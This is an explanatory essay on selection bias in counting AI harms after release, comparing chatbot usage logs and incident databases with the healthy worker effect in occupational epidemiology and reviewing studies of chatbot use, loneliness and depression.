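# Selection bias in monitoring AI systems for harm after release

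## How AI harms are counted after release

Companies test AI systems before releasing them, but many harms appear only in ordinary use, among people and in situations the tests didn't include. Monitoring after release is meant to find these harms and estimate how common they are. The providers, regulators and university researchers who do this monitoring almost never observe everyone a system has affected. They rely on current users, sampled conversations or reported incidents, and the harm itself can affect who appears in each of these groups. The resulting error is called selection bias. For example, a user whose depression deepens over months of talking to a chatbot may stop using it and disappear from the provider's records, or may come to depend on it and appear in them every day.

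Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, encountered this selection bias in factories and mines long before chatbots existed. Workers who fall ill tend to quit, so those who remain can look healthy even if the work is dangerous. Epidemiologists have developed several corrections for this bias, but how well they apply to AI depends on what the records of AI use and harm contain.

### Who is in the data

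Most of what researchers know about AI use comes from usage logs, which are providers' records of who used a system, when, and what the user and system wrote or did. These logs cover only active users, meaning people who used the system in a given period, such as a week. They contain nothing about people who never started using the system, or about former users after they stopped. They also omit people affected by AI that they don't use themselves. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI system deciding the insurance claim of someone who has never opened ChatGPT.

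Incident databases collect reported cases of harm, usually from news stories or submissions, and don't count the people exposed. *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the best known. The AI Incident Database (AIID), which relies on volunteers, had 1,460 incidents at the time, and 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to pick events out of the news. It listed 9,218 incidents, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to harm. A harmed person's case enters either database only if someone else notices it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 child-related incidents and found that all of them were recorded through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none included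 a child's own account. Large English-speaking companies are also over-represented, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents.

Surveys can reach people who don't appear in any log. Parikh and colleagues use a survey of 1,163 US adults that includes non-users for comparison; 57% of respondents used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. But people misjudge their own screen habits when asked, and a sample of that size is too small to study rare harms. A condition that affects 0.15% of people would be expected in about two respondents. Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes.

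A cohort study would do better because it follows the same people over time and can keep following those who stop using the system. Parikh and colleagues outline one in which researchers would recruit adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no diagnosis of depression, track their chatbot use for twelve months through questionnaires and phone logs, and count new depressive episodes. Such a study would still lose track of participants who drop out of it. Long-running cohorts linking AI use to health do not yet exist.

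Experiments assign people to an AI system or an alternative, ideally at random so that the groups are comparable at the start. They include only people who agreed to take part, and most measure one task over a short period, often with a model that is now outdated. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory. Such short experiments will miss a harm that takes a year of daily use to develop.

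### What a count is made of

Incident counts are the figures that reach newspapers and legislatures most easily, and they are hard to read. Mengesha and colleagues name three quantities that a raw count mixes together, and Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, give the same three. Written as a product, they are:

**recorded harms = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting probability**

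Exposure is contact with an AI system that could cause harm, measured in whatever unit suits the case, such as users, messages, hours or miles. Reporting probability is the chance that a harm that occurs is recorded in a given database. Suppose a database lists 40 harms for each of three hypothetical chatbots.

| Chatbot | Users in the year | Harm per user | Harms that occurred | Reporting probability | Recorded harms |
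|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200,000 | 1 in 500 | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| B | 20 million | 1 in 50,000 | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| C | 20 million | 1 in 5,000 | 4,000 | 1% | 40 |

Three chatbots could each have 40 reported incidents and still differ greatly in how much harm they do. Chatbot A could be a hundred times as dangerous to each user as chatbot B, which has a hundred times as many users. Chatbot C could have harmed ten times as many people as either, with journalists missing most of the cases. Similarly, if a chatbot's count doubles in a year, the cause may be a doubling in its number of users, the rate of harm per user, or the share of harms that get reported.

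Crash reports for driverless cars can be compared with the miles driven. US rules require operators to report certain crashes to the national road-safety regulator, and Mengesha and colleagues found 526 such reports for 2024 and 975 for 2025, a rise of 85%. They estimate that the cars drove 78 million miles in 2024 and 156 million in 2025, so reports per million miles fell from about 6.7 to about 6.3. If the legal duty kept the reporting probability roughly constant, the cars became no more dangerous per mile, and perhaps slightly less so. The uncertainty in the mileage (75 to 86 million, then 145 to 171 million) could hide a small change in either direction. The AIID held four matching incidents for each year, so anyone relying on it would have seen no change in the count.

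The reporting probability in the identity is an average over all the harms that occurred, so it can change when the mix of harms changes, even if each kind of harm is as likely to reach the database as before. The identity also assumes that each record stands for one real harm. The OECD monitor groups news articles within a rolling four-day window, so it may count a story that resurfaces later as a new incident.

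A version of the same arithmetic applies to usage logs. The provider knows its users' exposure well but is uncertain how likely a harm is to be found in the logs. For that to happen, the harmed user must still be using the system, the conversation must be sampled, and the harm must be visible in the text.

### Selection bias, confounding and the collider

A causal diagram helps define selection bias exactly. Each variable is a point, and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) includes a diagram of smoking, carrying matches and lung cancer, with arrows from smoking to carrying matches and from smoking to lung cancer. People who carry matches get lung cancer more often, although carrying matches does not cause it. This is confounding, which occurs when the exposure and the harm have a common cause. Comparing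 smokers only with smokers, and non-smokers only with non-smokers, removes it.

A collider is a variable that two others both cause. Looking only at cases where it occurred links its causes statistically, even if they are otherwise unrelated. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* uses the example of a university that admits people for academic ability, sporting ability or both. In a made-up pool of 1,000 applicants, half are good students, half are good athletes, and the two talents are unrelated, so each of the four combinations has 250 people. The university rejects the 250 with neither talent. Among those admitted, half of the good students are good athletes, while all of the weaker students are. A visitor would conclude that athletes tend to be worse students, although the pattern comes entirely from how the university selects applicants.

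Selection bias is error that arises when being observed depends on both the exposure, or a cause of it, and the harm, or a cause of it. In a causal diagram, "observed" is then a collider, meaning a variable that arrows reach from both sides. In a chatbot's log, the variable "active this week" can be a collider, because habit keeps heavy users active and distress may drive some people away. Among those who remain, heavy use and distress can look related even when neither affects the other. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) explain in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* that failing to adjust for a confounder can cause bias, as can adjusting for a collider. Someone working from a usage log adjusts for "active" without deciding to, because the log contains only active users.

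Some papers use the term "selection bias" more loosely. Parikh and colleagues, for example, count it as selection bias if adolescents prone to depression seek out chatbots for support. Under Hernán and colleagues' definition, this is confounding, because proneness to depression is a common cause of both the chatbot use and the later illness. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A researcher who measured mood before the first conversation can adjust for it, but adjusting for people missing from the data requires some information about them. Hernán and colleagues show that even a randomized trial can have selection bias if participants drop out after assignment.

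Selection bias differs from measurement error, in which the right people are in the data but the record about them is wrong, as when an automated classifier labels a joke about suicide as a plan. It also differs from random error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Selection bias does not, so an estimate from a log of several hundred million users can be very precise but still wrong.

A study can have an unusual sample without being biased. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, points to the classic study of smoking and lung cancer among British doctors. Doctors were not typical of the population, but the comparison between those who smoked and those who didn't was still sound. Simple shares are biased more easily than comparisons, because selection that depends on the harm alone is enough to distort them. If harmed users leave more often than others, for example,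 the harmed share of those remaining is too low. Researchers have long accepted that selection distorts such shares, but Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argue in *Collider scope* that researchers too often assume it doesn't distort comparisons.

Parikh and colleagues write that studying the health effects of AI from platform data is like studying smoking with data on cigarette purchasers only, because the data cover only active users, with no population denominator and no unexposed group. The analogy is good, but it covers two separate faults. First, a list of purchasers includes no non-smokers, so it offers no baseline. A survey or an outside comparison group could supply one. Second, smokers drop off the list when they quit, and some quit because they are ill. Adding non-smokers would not fix this. Even a comparison of heavy with light purchasers, which needs no non-smokers, would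 be biased if illness made people cut down or stop.

### Prevalence and cumulative incidence

How much it matters that some users leave depends on whether a monitoring report gives prevalence or cumulative incidence. Prevalence is the share of a group that has a condition at a given time. Cumulative incidence is the share of people starting out unharmed who have been harmed by a given time. A provider can calculate prevalence among active users from one week of logs, but to calculate cumulative incidence it has to find out what happened to everyone who started using the system, including those who left.

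OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which Mengesha and colleagues translate into more than 1.2 million people. This figure is a prevalence. It does not show whether ChatGPT caused the condition, and it cannot be converted into a yearly risk without knowing how long the condition lasts. In a fixed group of users who are all active every week of the year, a constant weekly prevalence of 0.15% is consistent with a cumulative incidence anywhere from zero, if the same people show the signs every week, to about 7.7%, if different people do each week. Users leaving the group would add further uncertainty.

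Analysts who need an exposure estimate tend to use whatever prevalence figure they can find. Mengesha and colleagues applied the 0.15% to every month of 2024 and 2025 and to every company's chatbot, and estimated about 4 million such conversations in the United States in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's own test results on difficult conversations, in which the share of undesired replies fell from around 60% to around 8% over the two years, to estimate 2.4 million bad replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By these estimates, total harm rose while harm per conversation fell by almost half. The fall may be real, but all of it comes from OpenAI's grading of its own replies, because the harm and exposure estimates both use the same 0.15%. The estimated harm per conversation would not have changed if suicidal users had begun to leave faster or stay longer.

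### The state of monitoring in 2026

How well placed are providers to do better? The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took stock in March 2026 in a publication numbered AI 800-4. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three online workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025: one with 33 people from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 members of a NIST consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers. From this material they derived six categories of monitoring:

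- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operational: is the service consistent across its infrastructure?
- human factors: is the system transparent to people, and is its output good?
- security: can it withstand attack and misuse?
- compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

The evidence comes from practitioners' comments to NIST and from published papers, so it shows where people struggle but not how many providers do what. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected them. The gap in this category closest to selection bias is that providers often do not know who their users are. One participant remarked that the stakes change if the users are children or doctors. How to find out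 without collecting identifying information is an unsolved problem. Employers face a similar problem when staff use personal accounts to ask a chatbot work questions. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, there may be no central body that could keep a log. In the counting identity, all of these gaps leave exposure unknown for the groups in which harm per user might be highest.

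Other complaints concern the probability that a harm is reported. Participants said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Answering only when unhappy would push estimates of harm upward, whereas the usual worry is under-reporting. Harm spread thinly over thousands of people may be impossible to see in any one of them, and incident logs have no good way to record it.

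Rao and colleagues also list the burden of tracking performance over long periods, which takes extra logging and a longer wait for results. A provider that chooses not to do this can publish the prevalence of harm among its active users every week, but it cannot determine what share of the people who signed up a year ago have since come to harm.

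## The healthy worker effect

In 1885 William Ogle, a physician at the General Register Office in London, compared the death rates of men in about a hundred occupations. He reported the results in a letter to the Registrar-General, the official who recorded births and deaths in England and Wales. He took the number of men in each occupation from the 1881 census and the number of deaths from the registers for 1880 to 1882. To allow for differences in age, he calculated how many men in a standard group of 64,641, aged between 25 and 65, would die in a year at the death rates of each occupation. The rates for all men produced 1,000 deaths, compared with 556 at the rates for clergymen and 2,182 at the rates for men with no occupation.

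The figure for coal miners was only 891, which surprised Ogle because they breathed coal dust in foul air and often died in accidents. He explained this partly by the fact that miners were picked men. A weak man would rarely become a miner or a blacksmith, and was more likely to become a tailor or work in a shop. A miner whose health failed had to find lighter work or stop working. Many such men became messengers, street sellers or general laborers, which was partly why those occupations had such high death rates (2,020 for general laborers in London), regardless of how the work itself affected health. Ogle saw no way to correct the figures for this.

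He also found a case where selection seemed to make a workforce look sicker. As tin mining in Cornwall declined, the number of miners there fell by 44% between 1871 and 1881. Ogle supposed that the strongest had emigrated to find work and left the weaker men behind. The Cornish miners' mortality figure was 1,839, more than twice that of Cornish men in general. Emigration could explain only part of this, since the miners' death rates from the early 1860s, before the decline, would still have given 1,449. But the example shows that departures can make a workforce look healthier or sicker, depending on who leaves.

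The effect got its present name almost ninety years later. *Healthy worker effect phenomenon* (Shah, 2009) traces the name to a 1974 study of rubber workers by McMichael and two colleagues. In 1976 McMichael defined the effect as the consistent tendency of employed people to have lower death rates than the general population.

That same year, *Low mortality rates in industrial cohort studies due to selection for work* (Fox and Collier, 1976) measured the parts of the healthy worker effect separately. It covered every man in Great Britain who had been exposed to vinyl chloride while making PVC plastic, including those who had since left the industry. In the first five years after joining, the men's mortality was as low as 37% of the rate expected for their ages. The gap had almost closed fifteen years after they joined. Among the men still alive at fifteen years, mortality was about 50% higher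 in those who had left the industry than in those still in it.

### The standardized mortality ratio

Fox and Collier used the standardized mortality ratio (SMR), which is still the usual way to compare a workforce with the general population. It is the number of deaths in the group divided by the number expected if its members had died at the population's rates:

**SMR = observed deaths ÷ sum of (person-years × population death rate)**

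A person-year is one person followed for one year. The sum runs over categories of age, sex and calendar year, so a workforce doesn't have a low SMR merely because its workers are young. An SMR of 1 means that the group died at the same rate as the population. Some authors multiply the SMR by 100.

A dangerous job can have an SMR below 1. Suppose a factory's workers contribute 20,000 person-years in their forties, when 4 in every 1,000 men in the population die each year, and 10,000 person-years in their fifties, when 10 in every 1,000 do. The expected number of deaths is 80 + 100 = 180. But the factory hires only fit men, who would die at 60% of the population's rate in a safe job, giving 108 deaths. Dust in the factory raises their death rate by a quarter, causing 27 more deaths, for a total of 135. The SMR is 135 ÷ 180 = 0.75.

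For this reason, an SMR of 1 is the wrong benchmark for a working population. *Health status of male steel workers at an electric arc furnace* gives 0.70 to 0.85 as the normal range for white men in jobs without hazards. The Italian steelworkers in that study had an SMR of 1.13, which is worrying compared with that range, even though it is unremarkable compared with 1. However, the study was small, and its 95% confidence interval (0.76 to 1.62) overlaps the normal range.

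Comparing workers with their colleagues can make a hazard easier to see. Shah gives the example of British gas workers, whom Richard Doll and colleagues studied in 1965. Those heavily exposed to the fumes of heated coal had an SMR of 1.05, those with intermediate exposure 0.90, and those with none 0.84. The SMR for heavily exposed men was 25% higher than for unexposed men in the same industry, although 1.05 on its own would suggest that the work was nearly harmless.

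### The hire effect and the survivor effect

The healthy hire effect is the part of the healthy worker effect that arises before work begins. Workers look healthier than the general population because sick people are less likely to be hired. The healthy worker survivor effect builds up afterwards, as people whose health suffers leave work and stop accumulating exposure. This makes long exposure look safer than it is.

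Comparing workers with other workers removes the hire effect if both groups had to meet the same standard to get the job. *Metalworking fluids and cancer mortality in a US autoworker cohort (1941–2015)* uses unexposed autoworkers as its comparison group for this reason, but cautions that the survivor effect remains. The workers least susceptible to harm stay longest, so they build up the most exposure.

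A made-up example shows how much difference this can make. A factory hires 1,000 people, including 200 who are frail in a way that no medical examination detects. Within five years, half of the frail workers and a tenth of the others leave, but nobody has died. Over the next twenty years, 20% of the frail people and 5% of the others die, wherever they work.

| Group | Frail | Others | Deaths in the next 20 years | Share who die |
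|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left within five years | 100 | 80 | 24 | 13.3% |
| Stayed longer | 100 | 720 | 56 | 6.8% |

The work in this factory is harmless, yet people with long exposure die half as often as people with short exposure. Hiring cannot explain the difference, because all 1,000 people passed through the same hiring process. If staying had raised everyone's risk of death by half, 84 of the 820 stayers would have died, or 10.2%, and long exposure would still look safer than short exposure.

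In a real workplace, the job may also cause some departures. In a causal diagram of the survivor effect, arrows run from past exposure to poorer health, from poorer health to leaving work, and from leaving work to later exposure, which ends when the worker leaves. Frailty, which researchers rarely measure, has arrows to both poorer health and death.

Offshore oil workers in Norway illustrate the middle of this chain. According to *Occupational exposures and kidney cancer*, they have had to renew a medical certificate every second year since 1990. Workers can lose the certificate because of conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and excess weight, which are also known or suspected risk factors for kidney cancer. Men at higher risk of the disease may therefore stop accumulating exposure earlier than their colleagues, which could hide a real hazard or even make it look protective.

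Adjusting for whether each person is still employed, the obvious remedy, can create a new error. Employment is a confounder because it affects later exposure and is linked to death through health, but it is also a consequence of earlier exposure. If both heavy exposure and frailty make people leave, employment is a collider, and the heavily exposed workers who remain will tend to be unusually robust. *Unstable hours, unequal health* describes the same feedback between health and working hours, and warns that standard regression can fail here. Statisticians developed the g-methods to handle this feedback.

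Researchers often do not try to reduce the healthy worker survivor effect. In *Confounding and the healthy worker survivor effect*, Park, Yuk and colleagues (2026) reviewed 16 studies of radiation risk among medical workers and found that only three had tried. All three adjusted for length of employment as though it were a fixed trait. The reviewers still rated all 16 studies as high quality under United Nations criteria.

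### Depletion of susceptibles and immortal time

Two other biases can make long exposure look safe, and they need different remedies. Depletion of susceptibles occurs when the most vulnerable people come to harm early, so those who remain look resistant. This can happen even if nobody quits or reduces their exposure. It can even affect randomized trials, as *Depletion-of-susceptibles bias in influenza vaccine waning studies* points out, because the groups become different after the trial begins.

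A hypothetical flu vaccine halves the monthly risk of infection and never wears off. A trial assigns 10,000 people to the vaccine and 10,000 to a placebo. In each group 2,000 people are susceptible, and nobody can catch the flu twice. Each month the flu infects 20% of the susceptible people still uninfected in the placebo group and 10% of those in the vaccine group. In the first month, 400 people in the placebo group and 200 in the vaccine group are infected. By the seventh month, about 105 people are infected in each group, because the placebo group has fewer susceptible people left. An analyst looking only at that month would conclude that the vaccine had stopped working.

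Comparing cumulative incidence helps here, but tracking people who leave would not, since nobody left. Over the seven months, about 1,580 people on placebo and 1,040 on the vaccine caught the flu. This comparison still understates the monthly protection, but it no longer makes the vaccine look ineffective. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* reports the same drift in simulated trials, where the estimated effect of a treatment changes from year to year as the two groups lose their susceptible members at different rates.

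Depletion also biases studies that start with people who are already exposed. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* calls this prevalent user bias. A study that enrolls people who have taken a drug for years includes only those who did not have the outcome of interest in the early years, so it can miss a side effect that occurs in the first month.

Immortal time bias occurs when an analyst credits an exposure with years that people had to survive to receive it. The autoworkers in *Metalworking fluids and cancer mortality in a US autoworker cohort (1941–2015)* had to work for three years before they could enter the study, so nobody in it could have died during those years. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 such workers die over the following ten years. Ignoring the time lost to deaths, that is 100 deaths in 10,000 person-years, or 10 per 1,000 person-years.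 If the analyst counts from the day of hire, the same deaths are spread over 13,000 person-years, and the rate drops to 7.7 per 1,000.

The autoworker study avoided this error by starting follow-up after the third year. It still missed people who left before then, a gap that epidemiologists call left truncation. Immortal time is the easiest of these biases to fix, because an analyst can move the start date without new data on the workers. Correcting the survivor effect requires data on workers' health and on what happened to them after they left.

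### How large the effect can be

Vinyl chloride causes cancer, so the chemical could have caused some of the changes that Fox and Collier saw over time. In *Quantification of the healthy worker effect*, Thygesen, Hvidtfeldt and colleagues (2011) chose Danish electricians because the trade has no generally recognized occupational disease. If electricians die less often than other men, selection is a more likely explanation than the work.

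The study used national registers covering all Danish men aged 26 to 56 from 1984 to 1992. It recorded whether each man was an electrician in a starting year and again two years later, then counted deaths over the following year. Men who were electricians both times died at 0.60 times the rate of men who were electricians at neither time (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.69). Men who were electricians only in the starting year died at 1.90 times that rate (1.50 to 2.40). Men who left the trade, which had no known hazard, therefore died at about three times the rate of those who stayed. A researcher with data only on the men who stayed might have concluded that electrical work cuts the risk of death by 40%.

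Illness explains much of the higher death rate among men who stopped working as electricians. Men who were electricians in the starting year and spent more than 91 days of the next year on sick leave died at 15.7 times the rate of those who kept working as electricians. Their odds of working as electricians again a year later were about a ninth as high. Even men who had moved to other jobs died at four times the rate of those who stayed at first, though this fell to 1.3 times after five or six years.

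When Thygesen and colleagues compared electricians with construction workers instead of all other men, the electricians' advantage mostly disappeared. The ratio for electricians who stayed was 0.90 after adjustment for age and year, and 1.01 after further adjustment for illness, unemployment and similar factors. Comparing workers with workers does not by itself remove the survivor effect, but this study also matched men by employment pattern, comparing stayers with stayers and leavers with leavers. This protected the comparison from the survivor effect because both trades were losing their sick workers in a similar way. A comparison of long with short exposure within one trade lacks that protection.

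Limiting the analysis to men who still had a job of some kind increased the bias. The death rate of former electricians rose from 1.80 to 2.17 times that of men who had not been electricians, which Thygesen and colleagues attributed to collider bias. A usage log has a similar limit built in. A marginal structural model, one of the g-methods, did not remove the bias either. The researchers suspected that employment status was too poor a measure of the men's underlying health.

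Epidemiologists disagree about whether the healthy worker effect is selection bias or confounding. Thygesen and colleagues call it confounding when follow-up is complete, because health affects both employment and death but nobody is missing from the data. The Danish registers, for example, recorded deaths as reliably for workers who left as for those who stayed. When people who leave disappear from the records, as they do from usage logs, the same process produces selection bias as defined in the previous section.

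The deficit in deaths was larger among South Korean medical workers who use diagnostic X-rays. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Healthy worker hire and survivor effects*, linked the radiation records of 93,918 such workers, registered between 1996 and 2011, to national records of deaths up to 2019 and cancers up to 2018. The SMR was 0.44 for men (0.42 to 0.46) and 0.53 for women (0.46 to 0.60). These are deficits of 56% and 47%, whereas occupational studies typically find about 20%. More than half of the men were physicians, but men in the other jobs also had an SMR of only 0.52.

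These ratios compare workers with the whole population, so they mostly reflect who gets hired, along with the advantages of education, income and access to care. *Component Associations of the Healthy Worker Survivor Bias in Medical Radiation Workers* (Lee, Jeong and Kim, 2025) looked for the survivor effect by measuring the links in the causal chain among the same people. Men with a cumulative dose above 1 millisievert left work slightly sooner than other men (hazard ratio 1.06, meaning a 6% higher rate of leaving). Exposed women left later than other women (0.82). People who had left were more likely to die than those still working (1.90 for men and 1.74 for women).

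The estimate for the remaining link, from leaving to later exposure, is less useful because it relies on cumulative dose, which cannot fall when someone stops work. In the 2024 study, correcting for the survivor effect by g-estimation raised the estimated risk from radiation for men and lowered it for women. This difference suggests that the survivor effect can bias estimates in opposite directions within one profession. The researchers suggest that women more often left for reasons unrelated to exposure, such as child care, or moved to jobs with less radiation.

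### Which diseases, and at what ages

The hire effect is usually strong for heart and lung disease and weak for cancer. Among Fox and Collier's vinyl chloride workers, early mortality from circulatory and respiratory disease was as low as 21% of the expected level, compared with 37% for all causes. A likely reason is that heart or lung disease can keep someone out of a job for years, whereas most people who later develop cancer show no sign of it when they apply.

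The survivor effect follows a different pattern. Fox and Collier found that respiratory disease and lung cancer had the biggest gaps in mortality between workers who left and those who stayed. Lung cancer may be hard to detect at hiring, but it can force a worker to leave shortly before death.

The apparent size of the healthy worker effect also depends on how harm is measured. The Korean workers died of cancer at 0.60 times the national rate but developed it at 0.97 times the national rate. Lee and colleagues suggest that medical workers get earlier diagnoses and survive longer. But part of the gap comes from thyroid cancer, which South Korean doctors have probably overdiagnosed through screening. Excluding it lowers the workers' rate of new solid cancers from 0.96 to 0.80 times the national rate. People who are easier to screen can therefore seem to have more disease, which partly hides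 how healthy they are.

Smoking may also explain some of these differences. *The healthy worker effect in US chemical industry workers* covered 114,683 employees and found an SMR of 0.79 for all causes, 0.70 for respiratory disease other than cancer and 0.83 for cancers related to smoking, but 0.97 for other cancers. It concludes that the workers probably smoked less than the general population. If so, much of their advantage came from habits and, unlike an advantage in initial health, need not fade in the years after hiring.

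A group of workers can also have a low overall SMR and still face a serious hazard. French nuclear workers had an SMR of 0.64 for all causes but 1.68 for cancer of the lining of the lung, according to *Updated Mortality Analysis of SELTINE, the French Cohort of Nuclear Workers, 1968–2014*.

Workers' mortality advantage over the general population usually shrinks with age. Danish electricians who stayed in the trade died at 0.61 times the population's rate in their thirties, 0.78 times in their forties and 1.00 times in their fifties. In three industrial studies that Shah tabulates, the ratio was between 0.64 and 0.81 for workers under 55, and between 0.90 and 0.96 for those aged 65 to 74. However, the advantage is larger for workers hired at older ages. In Fox and Collier's study, the ratio was 0.45 for workers who joined between the ages of 24 and 44 and 0.32 for those who joined between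 55 and 64, presumably because a man starting factory work at 60 has to be unusually fit.

The evidence on leavers is less consistent, and the two studies used different comparisons. Fox and Collier compared leavers with stayers and found the widest gap at ages 25 to 44. The Danish study compared leavers with the general population and found a clear excess only among men in their fifties. Dividing the Danish leavers' ratios by the stayers' gives about 2.3 for men in their thirties, 1.7 for men in their forties and 2.7 for men in their fifties. Leaving was thus a sign of poor health at each of these ages, but the younger stayers were so healthy that leavers of the same age looked closer to the general population.

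## Who starts using AI systems

Employers turn away people who are too ill to work, which produces the healthy hire effect. Chatbot users select themselves without any health screening, for reasons ranging from a job requirement to a breakup, so they may be healthier or sicker than non-users depending on the product and the harm. AI therefore has no counterpart to the standardized mortality ratio of 0.70 to 0.85 that is normal for men in safe jobs, and analysts have to find out who uses each product.

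### Who uses AI, and for what

In the US survey that Parikh and colleagues analyze, generative AI use varied widely, and it varied most by education. 73% of adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. About 20% of college-educated adults used generative AI every day, compared with 8% of adults without a college education. Adoption was highest among people aged 30 to 44, Black adults, graduates and households earning $100,000 or more. Use also varied by age in Hong Kong, where 38.5% of 1,800 adults used generative AI in 2024. *Relationship Between Generative AI Use and Life Satisfaction* reports that more than half of young adults used it, compared with less than a sixth of older adults.

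Younger, richer and better-educated people tend to be healthier, so AI users as a whole are probably healthier than average, like Ogle's picked men. But different people use AI for different purposes. In the US survey, 30% of Black adults used AI for health, such as checking symptoms, compared with 16% of white adults and 9% of Hispanic adults. These figures come from small samples. Parikh and colleagues think Black adults probably use AI for health more because they have more illness and less affordable care. If they are right, people who bring their symptoms to a chatbot may be sicker than average.

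A larger survey shows selection both lowering and raising the rate of depressive symptoms among AI users. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) questioned 20,847 people in the spring of 2025 for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. The 10.3% who used AI at least daily had higher incomes and more education, which normally go with less depression. Yet 32.0% of them had at least moderate depressive symptoms, compared with 25.9% of other respondents, and their odds of having such symptoms were still about 30% higher after adjustment for age, income, education and similar factors. Only personal use of AI, not use for work or school, was linked to depressive symptoms.

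*Generative AI Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a similar split among young adults. Those who used AI for emotional support had more depression and anxiety, while those who used it for learning had less. Perlis and colleagues caution that their results are equally consistent with depression leading people to use AI and with AI use causing depression.

### Hidden harm and exaggerated harm

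A made-up example shows how misleading a comparison with non-users can be. Suppose that 30% of lonely people and 10% of other people become depressed within a year if they use no AI. Two products, a writing assistant and a companion chatbot, differ only in who uses them. Each raises everyone's risk by a quarter, to 37.5% for lonely people and 12.5% for others.

| | Writing assistant | Companion chatbot |
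|---|---|---|
| Users who were lonely at the start | 10% | 70% |
| Non-users who were lonely at the start | 40% | 25% |
| Users who become depressed | 15% | 30% |
| Non-users who become depressed | 18% | 15% |
| Apparent risk ratio | 0.83 | 2.0 |
| True risk ratio | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The writing assistant looks protective because few of its users were already lonely when they started. The companion chatbot appears to double the risk because lonely people seek it out. Researchers who study medicines call this confounding by indication. Doctors prescribe drugs to people who are ill, so people who take a drug can be in worse health than those who don't, even if it helps them. In both columns, comparing lonely users with lonely non-users, and other users with other non-users, gives the true ratio of 1.25. This comparison requires knowing who was lonely before they started, which a usage log cannot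 show.

Leaving out non-users doesn't solve the problem. A regulator comparing the two products' users would find depression twice as common among the companion's users, although the products are equally harmful. If lonely people came to make up 30% of the writing assistant's users, the share of its users with depression would rise from 15% to 20% without any change in the product.

Interviews suggest that lonely people seek out companion chatbots. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes interviews with 18 active users, who often reported turning to a companion during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship.

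### The OpenAI and MIT experiment

Random assignment removes starting differences only between the groups that researchers assign. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week experiment with 981 people (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomized the form of the chatbot (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and the kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They then measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

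In a randomized trial of chatbot use, researchers detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever condition they were in. The amount of use wasn't randomized, so heavier use may not have caused the worse outcomes. Loneliness may have led some participants to talk to the chatbot for longer. The researchers measured loneliness at the start and could adjust for it, but that wouldn't account for a participant whose partner left in the second week and who then became lonelier and used the chatbot more.

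The experiment also couldn't test whether using a chatbot is worse than not using one, because everyone in it used ChatGPT. The lack of a difference between voice and text could mean that both are harmful or that neither is.

OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that voice users had better well-being than text users when the analysis held amount of use constant. This adjustment can undo the benefit of randomization. If both the mode (voice or text) and a person's loneliness affect how long they chat, then chat time is a collider, and voice and text users who chatted for equally long may have differed in how lonely they were.

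Phang and colleagues also found a link between very heavy use and signs of dependence among ordinary ChatGPT users, which makes it less likely that the link is peculiar to the experiment. But this adds little evidence that heavy use causes harm, because people in both groups chose how much to use ChatGPT.

Other experiments have compared chatbot users with people who weren't given a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to use Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for 21 days. Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. But participants who most wanted social contact tended to see the chatbot as more human, and participants who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. An average over volunteers may therefore miss the effects on people who would seek out a companion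 chatbot on their own. Fortune (2026) reported another experiment in which people paired with a random human became less lonely, but people assigned to a chatbot did not.

### Measuring people before they start

A study that measured people before their first conversation with an AI system could separate earlier loneliness from later harm. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, approximated this with old Reddit posts. They identified Replika users by phrases such as "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They compared the change in each user's language with the change among similar Reddit users. The Replika users' posts came to contain more language of loneliness, depression, suicidal thoughts and grief.

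This method cancels out lasting differences between the groups, but not recent changes such as a bereavement. If people turn to Replika when someone dies, their posts would become sadder even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of the grief may have been for the chatbot itself, since *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) examined how users mourned after the company removed a feature. Users may also first post in a forum months after their first conversation with the chatbot, so the "before" period may include some use.

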